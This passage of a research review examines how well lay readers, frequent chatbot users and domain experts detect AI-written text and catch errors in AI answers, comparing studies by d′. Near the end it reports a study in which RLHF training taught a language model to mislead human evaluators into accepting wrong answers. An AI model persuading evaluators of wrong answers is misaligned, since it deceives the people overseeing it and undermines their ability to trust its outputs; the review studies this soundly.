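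Frequent users may have succeeded partly because of differences that had little to do with style, such as length. In English, ChatGPT's medical answers averaged 210 words against 93 for the human ones, and frequent users detected 97% of them. They did worst on computer science encyclopedia entries (61%) and finance (73%), the two subjects where human and machine answers were closest in length. Many human answers also came from web forums and contained slang and abbreviations. The results for single subjects are unstable, since each rests on two to five volunteers and about 30 questions. On Chinese finance questions, novices did as well as frequent users, at 84%, but on another Chinese set novices detected only 13%.

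Wang and colleagues collected the most judgments from experienced people. Their 19 annotators, each judging texts in their native language, averaged 87.6% accuracy on nearly 9,000 examples from 16 datasets. Six annotators were undergraduates with a year or two of research on AI text detection, and the others were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

Accuracy varied widely around the average. Annotators scored 100% on several sets of Arabic, Chinese, Italian and Russian texts, about 80% on Kazakh Wikipedia articles and Russian academic summaries, and close to 50% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and tweets in Arabic dialect. Wikipedia may be difficult because language models are trained on so much of it that they imitate it well. Tweets are difficult because they are short. Many of the datasets had only one annotator, so it is hard to separate the difficulty of the material from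 the annotator's ability.

Wang and colleagues mostly used pairs of one human and one machine text, and often showed the annotators labeled examples beforehand, both of which make the task easier. If all the judgments had come from pairs, 87.6% accuracy would correspond to a d′ of 1.6, and an unbiased rater with that d′ would score about 79% on single texts. Wang and colleagues deliberately included no lay group for comparison, since they also wanted to measure the upper limit of human detection. Their study shows that good detection is possible in many languages, but it doesn't show how much the annotators' experience contributed.

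The annotators' cues overlap with those in Russell and colleagues' study. Human texts contained exact figures, names, dates and places, while machine texts were more general. Human texts also varied more in length, structure and mood, and had more local and religious color. The texts differed in presentation too. Machine texts had bullet points and formatting symbols, while human texts were often plain blocks, perhaps because of how researchers had collected and converted them. Some non-English machine texts also contained stray English, or Chinese in the middle of Japanese.

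Wang and colleagues then tried to remove these cues with new prompts, written by the annotators, that told the models to include specific details, avoid formulaic structure and vary length and tone. The same annotators judged new texts from 13 of the 16 datasets. Their accuracy fell in all 13, to an average of 72.5%. The 15-point difference between the two averages is approximate because they cover slightly different material. For paired texts, 72.5% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8, half the earlier value. The annotators also had an unusual advantage because they knew exactly which instructions the models had received. The prompts were least effective at adding cultural detail and varying structure. The generated Chinese student essays, for example, still used "firstly", "then" and "finally".

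Experience with chatbots has not always been enough for people to recognize even ordinary AI text. Wang and colleagues' survey of earlier work lists a test in which six experienced users scored from 41% to 94% on Reddit posts and paper abstracts written by GPT-3.5. Another four scored between 10% and 27% on a four-choice task, where guessing would average 25%. Both groups were judging text in English, which was not their native language.

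### When frequency of use made no difference

A larger experiment tested directly whether people who use AI more often are better at recognizing its writing. It is reported in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), the published version of *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. The 254 participants were native speakers of Czech, mostly students and graduates, with an average age of 24, and did not have to pass a detection test to take part. They rated how often they used language models on an eight-point scale, then read 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each and chose the human-written one in each pair. GPT-4o had written the other passage as a continuation of the same original text, with instructions to match its manner and style.

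Milička and colleagues expected frequent chatbot users to recognize AI text better, but the estimated effect of frequency of use was close to zero both in the group that received feedback (p = 0.40) and in the group that did not (p = 0.78).

This null result rules out a large effect but not a smaller one. For the group without feedback, the confidence interval is compatible with frequent users having about twice the odds of a correct answer across the whole eight-point scale, or scoring nearly 70% where people who never use AI score 50%. It excludes a gap as large as the one between Russell and colleagues' two groups. The analysis also controlled for participants' attitudes to AI, including whether AI fascinated them and whether they avoided it when writing something important. These attitudes are probably correlated with how people use AI, so controlling for them may have hidden some of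 the effect.

Immediate feedback, however, clearly helped. After each pair, half of the participants saw the correct labels for the two passages and whether they had been right. They averaged 65.1% correct, against 55.4% for those who saw their results only at the end. Their odds of answering correctly rose by about 5% with each pair. If steady, that rise would have taken them from roughly 55% correct at the beginning to 75% at the end, but the actual curve was quite irregular. The group without immediate feedback showed no such trend.

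The gain is about twice the five points that Clark and colleagues got from their best short training, even though Milička and colleagues didn't tell participants what to look for. Participants' most damaging belief was apparently that a person must have written the more readable passage. They found the AI passage more readable in about 70% of pairs, so this belief usually led them to the wrong answer. Feedback weakened the belief but did not remove it.

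Participants without feedback were least reliable when they were most confident. At the highest of seven confidence levels, they were right less than half of the time, and several were wrong so consistently that they must have been following a false rule. With feedback, high confidence went with high accuracy. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups (4.2 and 4.3), so feedback changed which answers people felt confident about. Among participants without feedback, those who believed that AI writes grammatically did better than those who doubted it, which fits the difference that Russell and colleagues found between their two groups of freelancers.

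### What could explain the difference

The table lists all these results as d′ for single texts, which makes them easier to compare. For pairs, this is the d′ that would produce the reported accuracy. Wang and colleagues' results are treated as if they had all come from pairs.

| Raters | Material | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, five frequent users | Articles, first batch | 3.3 |
| The same five | Articles, later batches | 2.6 |
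| Russell and colleagues, four others | Articles, first batch | 0.1 |
| Guo and colleagues, frequent users | English answers, in pairs | 1.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, researchers and practitioners | Many kinds, mostly pairs | 1.6 |
| The same annotators | After re-prompting | 0.8 |
| Milička and colleagues, with feedback | 100-word passages, in pairs | 0.5 |
| Milička and colleagues, without feedback | 100-word passages, in pairs | 0.2 |

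Some of the gap between the highest and lowest scores comes from the length of the texts. If every sentence contributes a little independent evidence, d′ grows with the square root of length. The later batches in Russell and colleagues' study averaged about 750 words, so a d′ of 2.6 there would shrink to about 0.95 on a 100-word passage. At that level, the same five people would score about 75% on Milička and colleagues' pairs. This calculation is idealized and may overestimate accuracy on the short passages, because Milička and colleagues cut them from the middle of longer texts, removing the openings and cheerful conclusions that frequent users relied on. Length accounts for a lot of the gap, but 75% would still be far better than the 55% that Czech participants scored without help.

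Language looks like a weaker explanation. Knowing which English words chatbots overuse doesn't help with Czech text, but Wang and colleagues' annotators did very well in Chinese, Italian and Russian. The prompt probably matters more. Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o a title and asked for an article, which left it free to write in its usual style. Milička and colleagues gave nearly the same model 500 words by a human author and told it to continue in the same style. In Wang and colleagues' study, accuracy dropped after re-prompting, which shows that instructions alone can remove much of what experienced raters depend on.

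The remaining factor is the raters' experience, and what they use chatbots for seems to matter. One of the four freelancers who scored near chance used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama every day, but worked in finance and did not use them for writing. Three of the five successful raters used chatbots only weekly, but they edited, proofread or wrote with them. Someone who asks a chatbot for a fact or a formula reads the answer for its content, while an editor preparing a machine draft for publication has to find the phrases that sound wrong, and will notice when they recur in drafts on other subjects. Milička and colleagues asked participants only how often they used language models, so their measure does not distinguish editing from looking up facts.

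Perhaps these people were already good readers of prose before they used a chatbot. All ten of the later recruits had professional experience in writing or editing. But the four unsuccessful freelancers included a writer who had used ChatGPT a few times and a copywriter and English tutor who had never used AI. In these cases, neither writing for a living nor daily chatbot use was enough by itself, while people with both sometimes excelled. This comparison rests on one or two people of each kind, so a single different recruit could change the conclusion. Individual ability probably plays some part too. Milička and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with higher nonverbal intelligence were better at detection, whereas those who spent more time online or on their phones were not.

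Familiarity can also raise people's scores without improving their judgment. Loth and colleagues found that participants who said they knew more about fake news were more accurate at judging whether a human or a machine had written a text (r = 0.35). But nearly all of the texts in that study were machine-written, so if this knowledge only made participants more suspicious, they would still have scored higher. Frequent chatbot users may have the same advantage in any study that reports only the share of AI texts they caught.

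Feedback may explain the results of both the successful editors and the Czech students. People who edit machine drafts for a living see labeled examples all day, because they know that the chatbot's drafts are AI-written and know, or used to know, that their colleagues' manuscripts are human-written. Participants in Milička and colleagues' experiment got much the same feedback, but on 17 pairs instead of over months or years. If this account is right, experience helps to the extent that it lets people compare texts whose authors they know, and hours of chatbot use will predict little. It would also explain why Annotator 3 failed so completely with a model that was new to everyone. No study has tested the idea properly, which would require randomly assigning people to edit machine text for some weeks and then testing them on full-length articles by other models.

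### Whether the skill lasts as models change

All the results above for experienced users come from models released before 2025. Even recent studies of human readers often test old models. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), for instance, reports judgments of texts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. Participants rated GPT-4o's texts 0.498 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is the midpoint between human and machine. There is only indirect evidence of how well frequent users would recognize text from 2026 models.

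Some evidence suggests that the familiar cues have not disappeared. Desai and colleagues, who include Russell, asked 2026 models to explain why they judged a text to be AI-written, and the explanations matched traits that earlier research had found in AI writing. The models could also tell the companies' styles apart. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Models can pick up patterns that people would miss, so these results show that AI text still has detectable patterns, but not that people can detect them.

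Newer text seems somewhat harder to identify. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) compared three generations of language models, each as both writers and detectors. Second-generation detectors were right about 62% of the time on text from their own generation and 58% on text from the third. Third-generation detectors also did worse on third-generation text, falling from 95% to just under 92%. Since even the up-to-date detectors did worse, most of the drop seems to come from the text itself being harder to identify, rather than from outdated knowledge like that of a rater who has learned an older model's habits.

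Human writing also changes, which can make a cue unreliable. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found signs that some researchers now avoid words that readers associate with AI, while less noticeable AI habits, such as using "is" and "are" less often, continue to spread in paper abstracts. Once authors remove "delve" from machine-edited text, a rater who looks for that word will miss more AI writing. If people pick up AI phrases from what they read, a rater who relies on those phrases will also mistake more human writing for AI writing.

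Many people who use AI don't try to hide it, though, and the old cues then still help a lot. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), human raters looked for AI use in an online survey and suspected 17.9% of the answers. Automatic checks flagged all but six of the participants whom the raters suspected (80%), and another 11 whom the raters did not suspect. The checks could also be wrong, so this agreement doesn't measure the raters' accuracy. The paper attributes the raters' success mainly to respondents not trying to avoid detection.

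A frequent user's knowledge probably stays useful longer than a written list of cues, because it grows with every new model the person works with. Four of Russell and colleagues' five raters could recognize text from a model they had never seen and describe what was new about it. The fifth had passed the same entrance test and done well on the next two batches, but missed every humanized article. A past score is therefore good evidence about the models it covers, but raters need a new test with known answers whenever the models change.

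## Whether domain experts recognize AI text in their own field

Frequent chatbot users who recognize AI text mostly recognize its style. A domain expert may also be able to judge by the content. A cardiologist reading a summary of a drug trial might notice a dose that no colleague would prescribe, or a missing side effect that every colleague would mention, and conclude that no cardiologist wrote it. Lay readers can't make this judgment, which can work even when the prose is flawless.

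The method works only if the model makes mistakes that human authors in the field make less often. Suppose an expert notices every such mistake and calls a text AI-written whenever it contains one. If 30% of the AI texts and 5% of the human texts contain a mistake, the expert will correctly classify 62.5% of a balanced set. The accuracy of this rule is 50% plus half the difference between the two error rates. If a better model makes mistakes in only 10% of its texts, accuracy falls to 52.5%, even though the expert knows as much as before. The rule does worse than guessing if people make more mistakes than the model, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' questions about stories.

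### The Dennett experiment

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues set up a good test of whether subject knowledge helps readers recognize AI text. They further trained GPT-3, now several generations old, on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind. They then asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, collecting one answer from him and four from the model to each, without discarding the model's weaker answers. Readers had to pick Dennett's answer out of the five, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

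The last column of the table shows how well an unbiased rater of the same ability would do on single texts, as estimated with signal detection theory.

| Readers | Number | Picked the human answer | Equivalent on single texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists on Dennett | 25 | 51% | 70% |
| Philosophy blog readers | 302 | 48% | 68% |
| Ordinary research participants | 98 | 24% | 53% |

The specialists scored far above chance but well below the 80% that Schwitzgebel and colleagues had predicted, and hardly better than the blog readers. With only 25 specialists, their real advantage over the blog readers could be several points larger or nonexistent, but knowing Dennett's work in depth is unlikely to help much. General familiarity with philosophy may have been enough to do this well. The ordinary participants had a slightly different task, which was to pick out the answer of an actual human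 philosopher rather than Dennett's in particular.

On two of the ten questions, the specialists chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. One of these was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett answered that smart machines don't have beliefs because they are not autonomous agents, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. One of the model's answers was that some robots already have beliefs, and it mentioned Rodney Brooks's work at MIT. Eleven specialists chose that answer and five chose Dennett's.

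Schwitzgebel (2025), in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, argues that the specialists were misled by what they knew. Dennett was famous for the view that anything, even a chess computer, has beliefs if we can predict its behavior by assuming it does. He became more skeptical about AI late in life, but that was a small part of his published work, so the model's answer was more typical of him than his own. Among ordinary participants, who mostly had no such expectations, 18 of 47 (38%) picked Dennett's answer, compared with 20% of the specialists. The gap could be chance in groups this small, but if subject knowledge helped, the specialists should have done better.

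Experts in other fields probably have the same problem. An expert who asks whether a colleague would say something is judging whether it is typical, and language models are good at producing what is typical. People also change their minds and sometimes hold unusual views, so an expert may mistake a colleague's real statement for a machine's error. In retrospect, Schwitzgebel also thinks the model captured Dennett's content better than the wit of his prose, so the specialists might have done better by paying more attention to style.

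### Abstracts written with and without the paper

Research abstracts allow a rough comparison between cases where the model had the facts and cases where it had to invent them. Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the titles of medical papers and the style of the journals, so it had to make up the results. *Do teachers spot AI?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the outcome: reviewers still took 32% of the AI abstracts for human work and flagged 14% of the genuine ones as AI. That gives a TPR of 68%, an FPR of 14% and a d′ of about 1.5. The reviewers described the AI abstracts as vaguer and more formulaic.

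Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, instead gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the full text of machine learning papers apart from their abstracts. The papers all predated ChatGPT's release. Thirty-three readers with training in the field judged whether each abstract was written by a human, written by AI, or written by a human and then edited by AI. They were right about 35 of 98 abstracts, or 36%, compared with 33% expected from guessing. They recognized only three of the 33 fully AI-written abstracts as such.

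These readers suspected at least some AI involvement in 18 of the 32 human-written abstracts (56%) and 13 of the 33 AI-written ones (39%), so their mistakes didn't come simply from being too trusting. The samples are too small to conclude that they tend to suspect human writing more often than AI writing, but the results show no sign that they could tell the two apart.

Their explanations show that an accurate observation about content can lead to the wrong conclusion. One reader correctly attributed an abstract to AI because it presented a novel solution without discussing what was wrong with existing research. Another suspected AI because an abstract gave no results and no detail about its method, but a person had written it. The omission was a real flaw, but it was poor evidence of who wrote the text because researchers also leave things out of abstracts.

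Access to the paper plausibly explains part of the gap, because when the model summarizes real research, the findings are largely correct and an expert has much less to object to. It may not explain all of the gap, since the two studies also differ in their models, fields and reviewers.

Expertise in language does not seem to solve the problem either. Casal and Kessler (2023) asked applied linguists, who study how people use and learn language, to judge whether people or AI had written the abstracts of four studies. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, report that the linguists could not do so reliably. Kendro and colleagues then compared 120 essays by four versions of ChatGPT with 240 by people and found clear differences on all six of their measures of vocabulary. The two newest versions differed most from people. Essays are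 not abstracts, but the linguists quite possibly missed differences that a computer could have counted, such as how evenly words are distributed, because people do not count these as they read.

### Teachers and student essays

Teachers may be good at recognizing AI essays because they know both their subject and how their students write about it. Fleckenstein and colleagues thought this knowledge might help teachers because they could recognize typical student mistakes or find the AI essays suspiciously perfect.

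In Fleckenstein and colleagues' first experiment, 89 trainee teachers at a German university judged four English essays, two by students and two by ChatGPT. Each pair had one good essay and one poor one. The essays discussed whether a teacher's rapport with students matters more than knowledge of the subject. To get a poor essay from ChatGPT, the researchers gave it the official description of low-scoring work from the TOEFL, a standard English test.

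The trainees labeled 45.1% of the AI essays and 46.3% of the student essays AI-written, so they could not reliably tell the two apart (d′ was about zero). They did worst on the low-quality AI essay, which 59.8% attributed to a student. AI can easily be prompted to make the mistakes that might have identified a student's essay. The trainees' confidence averaged about 77% on a scale from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certainty), but their accuracy was 49%.

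Trainees are not a strong test of expertise, and these trainees were also reading a foreign language. A second experiment with 200 experienced teachers had a similar overall result, although Fleckenstein and colleagues found some signs that more experienced teachers judged more accurately. The small number of texts in the first experiment is a bigger limitation than the number of teachers, because with only two AI essays, one unusually convincing essay could have lowered everyone's score.

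Other teachers have done better. Tal Waltzer, Gail Heyman and colleagues gave high school teachers and students pairs of essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT. The teachers were right about 70% of the time and the students 62%, according to UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers*. Choosing between two essays is easier than judging one, and the teachers' score corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7, which would give 64% on single essays. Well-written student essays were the hardest to tell from ChatGPT's, which suggests that teachers partly took polished writing as a sign of AI. TESOL's *(How) Can I Tell If ChatGPT Wrote My Students' Assignments?* puts teachers' best accuracy across several studies at about 70%, and *DEDICAITE* cites the same figure for medical and humanities scholars who know student writing well.

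Accuracy in an experiment may not carry over to ordinary marking, where nobody tells the teacher that half of the work is AI-written. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, researchers submitted AI-written answers to five university modules without warning the markers. The markers flagged four of the 63 submissions for any kind of misconduct and mentioned AI in only two cases. They were not trying to detect AI, so the study measures how often they became suspicious during normal work, not how well they could detect AI if they tried.

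Telling markers to be more suspicious would catch more AI work but also lead to more false accusations, and the consequences can be severe. Akpinar and colleagues recount that the University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student in early 2025 after faculty reviewers judged that parts of his exam answers resembled ChatGPT's. The student said he had used AI only to check grammar.

### Professional panels in the Ramos review

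*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on whether people can recognize AI-generated text, images and voices. Many tested small groups of professionals on text from their own field. Ramos concludes that people in general are not reliably better than chance. Results for professionals vary widely, and the statistical method makes some of them look weaker than they are.

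Ramos calculated a 95% confidence interval for each result using the number of raters as the sample size, as if each rater had made a single judgment. With the type of interval that Ramos used, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, a result is clearly above chance only if accuracy exceeds

50% + 98% / √n

where n is the number of raters. The last column of the table applies this formula to some of the panels.

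| Raters | Material | n | Reported result | Needed to beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical therapy application raters | Personal statements | 2 | 97% and 99% | 119% |
| Poets | Poetry | 2 | 100% | 119% |
| Medical school admissions readers | Personal statements | 17 | 56% | 74% |
| Oral and maxillofacial surgeons | Full manuscripts | 20 | 54% | 72% |
| University English instructors | English–Arabic translations | 20 | 28% of machine translations | 72% |
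| Trainee teachers | Student essays | 60 | 49.9% | 63% |
| University lecturers | Thesis excerpts | 63 | 57% of AI, 64% of human texts | 62% |

No panel of two can pass this test, because it would need to score above 100%. The method also gives the two near-perfect panels similar intervals, from about a third to 100%, although the evidence behind them is very different. Both poets correctly identified one AI poem. If each was choosing between two poems, two people guessing would both be right a quarter of the time. The physical therapy raters' scores of 97% and 99% imply many more judgments, and someone guessing would almost never get 97 of 100 statements right.

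The right sample size depends on the question. These two raters could almost certainly recognize these statements, and the sample size for that question is the number of judgments they made. Testing whether people in their profession can generally do so requires more raters and a measure of how much they differ, which Ramos could not calculate because most of the studies reported only pooled results. Counting only raters can also make a result look too certain when many people have judged only a few texts. An analysis that accounts for differences among both raters and texts avoids both errors.

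The method also makes it hard to compare professionals with lay readers. Only two of the 24 text results in the review were clearly above chance, and neither came from a professional panel. One came from 576 ordinary Hungarian readers of narrative texts, who were right 66% of the time, whereas a panel of eight surgeons would have needed 85% to be clearly above chance.

Even with better statistics, however, most of these panels would not look like good detectors. The lecturers' TPR of 57% and FPR of 36% give a d′ of about 0.5, close to that of the general participants in the TURING study. The surgeons scored only 54%, although manuscripts of about 2,500 words should have given them plenty of chances to notice a medical claim that seemed wrong.

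The instructors' 28% is harder to interpret, and it does not show that instructors are worse than chance. Ramos treats it as an accuracy, but it is a true positive rate, the estimated chance that an instructor recognized a machine translation as such. If the instructors also called 28% of the human translations machine-made, they were guessing with a lean towards "human", and were right half of the time. If they called only 5% of the human translations machine-made, their d′ was about 1.1, a moderate level of skill.

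Accuracy in identifying AI-written personal statements varied widely. The two physical therapy raters were almost perfect, while 17 medical school admissions readers were right 56% of the time and eight spine surgery faculty and fellows could not identify the author. All three groups judged statements for applications in their own field, so working in the field can't by itself explain the difference. The AI statements in the physical therapy study may have resembled one another, perhaps because they came from similar prompts, or the two raters may have known something about AI writing that the others didn't. Their close agreement (a kappa of 0.92) doesn't favor either explanation, because if half of the statements were AI-written, two raters with 97% and 99% accuracy would reach that kappa even if they made their mistakes independently.

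The models were not always recent either. The surgeons' 2026 study used ChatGPT-4, and another 2026 study in the review used GPT-4o.

### Separating subject knowledge from chatbot use

A professional who recognizes AI text may have learned how by using a chatbot at work. Most studies of experts cannot rule this out because they describe their raters only by profession. Waltzer, Heyman and colleagues found that neither experience with ChatGPT nor teaching English was associated with higher accuracy, a result UC San Diego reports as surprising. But the study dates from ChatGPT's early days, when few teachers could have had much practice with it, and people with ChatGPT experience may not have edited its drafts.

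All participants in the study by Akpinar and colleagues had used language models, and 71% reported good or in-depth familiarity with them. Those who guessed authorship still performed at chance on abstracts from their own field. This is evidence that subject knowledge and ordinary chatbot use together are not enough to recognize AI text. Similarly, a finance worker in Russell and colleagues' study used chatbots every day but could not recognize their writing. The Akpinar study can't show how much difference chatbot use makes, because it had no group of non-users and Akpinar and colleagues considered their sample too small to analyze the effect of experience. The abstracts were also short, and the readers may never have used the model that wrote them.

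A better test would have experts and non-experts judge the same texts from the experts' field, with each group including some people who regularly edit AI drafts and some who do not. The model should write half of its texts from accurate source material and half from a title alone. If experts do better than non-experts only on the texts written from a title, their advantage comes from noticing bad content and will shrink as models make fewer mistakes. If people who edit AI drafts do better on both kinds of text, whether or not they are experts, they are recognizing the style.

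## How subject knowledge helps raters catch substantive errors

Subject knowledge should matter far more when raters have to find mistakes than when they judge authorship, where a mistake is only a clue to who wrote the text. A rater who doesn't know the facts has nothing to compare the text with. Studies of medical answers, translations and computer code mostly support this, but they also show that knowledgeable people miss many errors. Sometimes raters lack time or the right document rather than knowledge.

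### Four steps to catching an error

To catch an error, a rater first has to notice a claim that could be checked. The rater then compares the claim with their own knowledge or a source and decides whether it is wrong. This decision takes judgment, because two statements can differ and both be acceptable. Finally, the rater weighs how much the error matters, since a wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong publication date. A rater who fails at any of the first three steps misses the error, and one who misjudges its importance may dismiss it as trivial.

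A user of HealthTap, a website where doctors answer medical questions, asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema. GPT-3's answer, which Shekar and colleagues reproduce, was that the surgery might improve the condition, with no guarantee. The HealthTap doctor answered no. Subcutaneous emphysema is air trapped under the skin, usually because of a collapsed lung, and doctors treat it by draining the air from around the lung with a tube. It is different from the lung disease usually called emphysema, which surgeons do sometimes treat with lung reduction surgery.

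A lay rater would probably stop at the first step, because GPT-3's answer is short and cautious and gives little reason for suspicion. A more careful lay rater might search the web for the operation and "emphysema" and would find plenty of reliable pages confirming that the operation treats emphysema. Those pages are correct but concern the wrong disease, so the search would make the rater more confident in a wrong answer.

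A frequent chatbot user might recognize the vague "possible but not guaranteed" as typical chatbot hedging and decide to check it. But checking it requires the same medical knowledge, and a search would return the same misleading results.

A physician should see at once, without searching, that the question confuses two conditions and that GPT-3's answer is wrong because it repeats the confusion. The physician also knows that the error matters because a person with a collapsed lung may need treatment soon and shouldn't wait for an elective operation. However, a physician who reads quickly could take "emphysema" in its usual sense and miss the error too.

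Because the steps follow one another, their success rates multiply:

errors caught = noticed × compared correctly × judged correctly

Suppose a lay rater notices 40% of wrong claims, makes the right comparison for half of those, and then judges 90% of them correctly. The rater catches 18% of the errors. A perfect reference book would raise this only to 36%, because the rater would not look up the 60% of wrong claims that went unnoticed. An expert who notices 80% and succeeds 90% of the time at each of the next two steps catches 65%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why giving people a search engine may help less than expected, and why even a good expert can miss a third of the errors.

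Most of the ChatGPT users interviewed in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) thought they could generally tell when it was wrong, especially on subjects they already knew. One participant relied on the wording instead, and sometimes suspected an error because "that was a weird way to say it". That wouldn't work with the emphysema answer, which is worded normally. The interviews also can't show how many errors people missed, because participants could only report the ones they noticed.

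### Lay readers of medical answers

To measure how well lay people catch medical errors, Shekar and colleagues asked 96 online participants whether answers to patients' questions were valid. Each participant read ten answers from a pool of 90. Doctors had written 30 of these and GPT-3 had written the other 60, of which physicians had graded 30 as accurate and 30 as inaccurate. Participants did not know which were which.

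The participants rejected 13% of the inaccurate AI answers (the TPR) and 5% of the accurate ones (the FPR), which gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a bias of about +1.4 towards accepting an answer. They could therefore distinguish accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones only slightly, and accepted most of both. They rejected doctors' answers more often, at 19%.

One reason may be that the doctors' answers were harder to read. Participants rated their understanding of these answers at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.48 for the inaccurate AI answers. The doctors wrote in fragments, with typing errors, while GPT-3 wrote complete, tidy sentences. People who can't check the medical content may well assume that an answer they understand easily is correct. Participants were also about as willing to follow the inaccurate AI advice (3.85 out of 5) as the accurate advice (4.00), a difference that was not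 statistically significant.

The 13% figure probably makes lay readers look somewhat worse than they are. The four physicians graded each answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" for accuracy. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" counted as inaccurate, even though no physician had graded it "no". Participants who accepted such an answer had not necessarily missed a clear mistake.

The physicians' grades may also have been too strict. Three of the four also graded the doctors' answers, knowing which answers came from AI, and gave the AI answers significantly lower marks for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians graded the same answers without knowing their source and found no significant difference. Although the two groups were different people, general strictness can't explain the result, since a strict physician would have marked the doctors down too. The most likely explanation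 is that knowing the source influenced the grades, which is a problem when those grades define what counts as an error.

GPT-3's share of inaccurate answers is a poor guide to the accuracy of current chatbots. The readers' behavior is more likely to have stayed the same, because newer models write at least as clearly and lay people still lack the medical knowledge to check their answers.

### Professional translators and crowdworkers

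Translation offers a more direct comparison, because crowdworkers and professionals have rated the same texts on the same scale. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used news texts translated from English into German and from Chinese into English, some by people and some by leading machine translation systems of 2020. Raters saw each segment, usually about a sentence, beside the original and could scroll through the rest of the document. They scored each translation from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The raters were 276 crowdworkers for English to German, 70 for Chinese to English, and six professional translators for each language pair.

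The averages below combine the scores that Freitag and colleagues report for individual translators and systems.

| Translations | Crowdworkers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, by people | 5.18 | 4.79 |
| English to German, by machine | 5.00 | 3.68 |
| Chinese to English, by people | 5.06 | 4.32 |
| Chinese to English, by machine | 5.01 | 3.98 |

The crowdworkers gave all the translations, human and machine, scores of about 5. For both language pairs, the gap between human and machine translation is about six times as large in the professionals' scores as in the crowdworkers'. Each segment got three professional ratings but only one crowdworker rating. This makes the professionals' averages steadier but doesn't explain why their gap is wider.

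Most of the errors the crowdworkers missed were errors of meaning. Freitag and colleagues asked a separate group of professional translators to mark every error and classify it by type and severity. For German, the machine translations received 2.9 times as many error points as the human ones, and 4.3 times as many for mistranslation. A mistranslated sentence can be good German, so a rater has to compare it closely with the English to see the problem. The crowdworkers could see the English, but that was evidently not enough for them to catch these errors.

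The crowdworkers also undervalued a human translation into German that linguists had reworded as freely as possible without changing its meaning. The professionals ranked it above every machine translation, while the crowdworkers ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues attribute this to a preference for literal translations that are easy to rate. A crowdworker can correctly notice that a free translation departs from the original wording, but needs to know the language well to decide that the meaning is intact.

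Freitag and colleagues' study can't give a TPR for either group because it uses the professionals' error marks as the standard. If all the professionals overlooked the same mistake, the data wouldn't show it. Their judgment has some independent support, though. One group of professionals scored the translations and a different group marked errors. Neither knew where the translations came from, and both ranked every human translation above every machine translation.

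Crowdworkers were once a more reasonable choice for judging machine translations. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting their use tested older systems, and that the findings may not hold for better ones. Anyone can spot a garbled sentence, but as systems improve, more of the remaining errors are fluent sentences with the wrong meaning, which only someone who knows both languages well will catch.

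### Programmers with a search engine

Programmers can test an answer by running its code, which should make errors in programming answers easier to find than errors in translations or medical advice. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), 12 people with programming experience assessed answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. For each question, they saw one answer by ChatGPT and one by a person. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong.

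The participants recognized wrong answers as wrong only 61% of the time, even though they had tools that most raters lack and had all tested code from at least one answer.

Running code reveals only some errors. The researchers analyzed 517 ChatGPT answers and found mistakes in 52%. Only 2% of the faulty pieces of code had syntax errors, which are hard to overlook because they stop a program from running, while 48% had faulty logic and 39% misused existing software. The most common problem overall was that ChatGPT had misunderstood the question, which happened in 54% of the wrong answers. For example, one person asked why the part of a web page for uploading files did not appear. ChatGPT gave advice about file paths and server settings, but the problem was in the page's layout code. Each piece of advice might be true, so a rater who checks the claims one by one could find nothing wrong.

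Participants who said they were more familiar with a question's topic were not significantly less likely to overlook a wrong answer, even though half of the participants blamed their mistakes on a lack of expertise. The result is only weak evidence against their explanation, because 12 people and 56 rated pairs of answers are too few to rule out a considerable effect. Participants could also skip questions on unfamiliar topics, which removed many of the cases where a lack of knowledge would have mattered most. In addition, how familiar people said they were with a topic may not match what they knew.

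Time pressure may have mattered more. The participants had 20 minutes, or a little over four minutes for each pair of answers. The researchers who decided which answers were wrong spent about 216 hours on 517 answers, or about 25 minutes each, although this included judging style and working out how to classify errors. The participants fell short of the researchers' standard partly because they had less time.

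### When more time or a source closes the gap

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to questions about passages. For each question, the readers saw two possible answers, which one a language model had chosen, and its argument for that choice. They could consult the passage, so in principle they had everything they needed except time. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and were paid more if they were right.

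The readers needed no special knowledge, because the passage contained the answer. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The readers had time to read at most a fifth of a passage and had to rely on the model's argument for the rest.

Wen and colleagues had the readers judge the model's output before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that uses preference labels. They used two reward models, one based on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. They report how often readers accepted wrong answers. The table below instead shows the share of wrong answers that readers caught, with the two earlier studies included for comparison.

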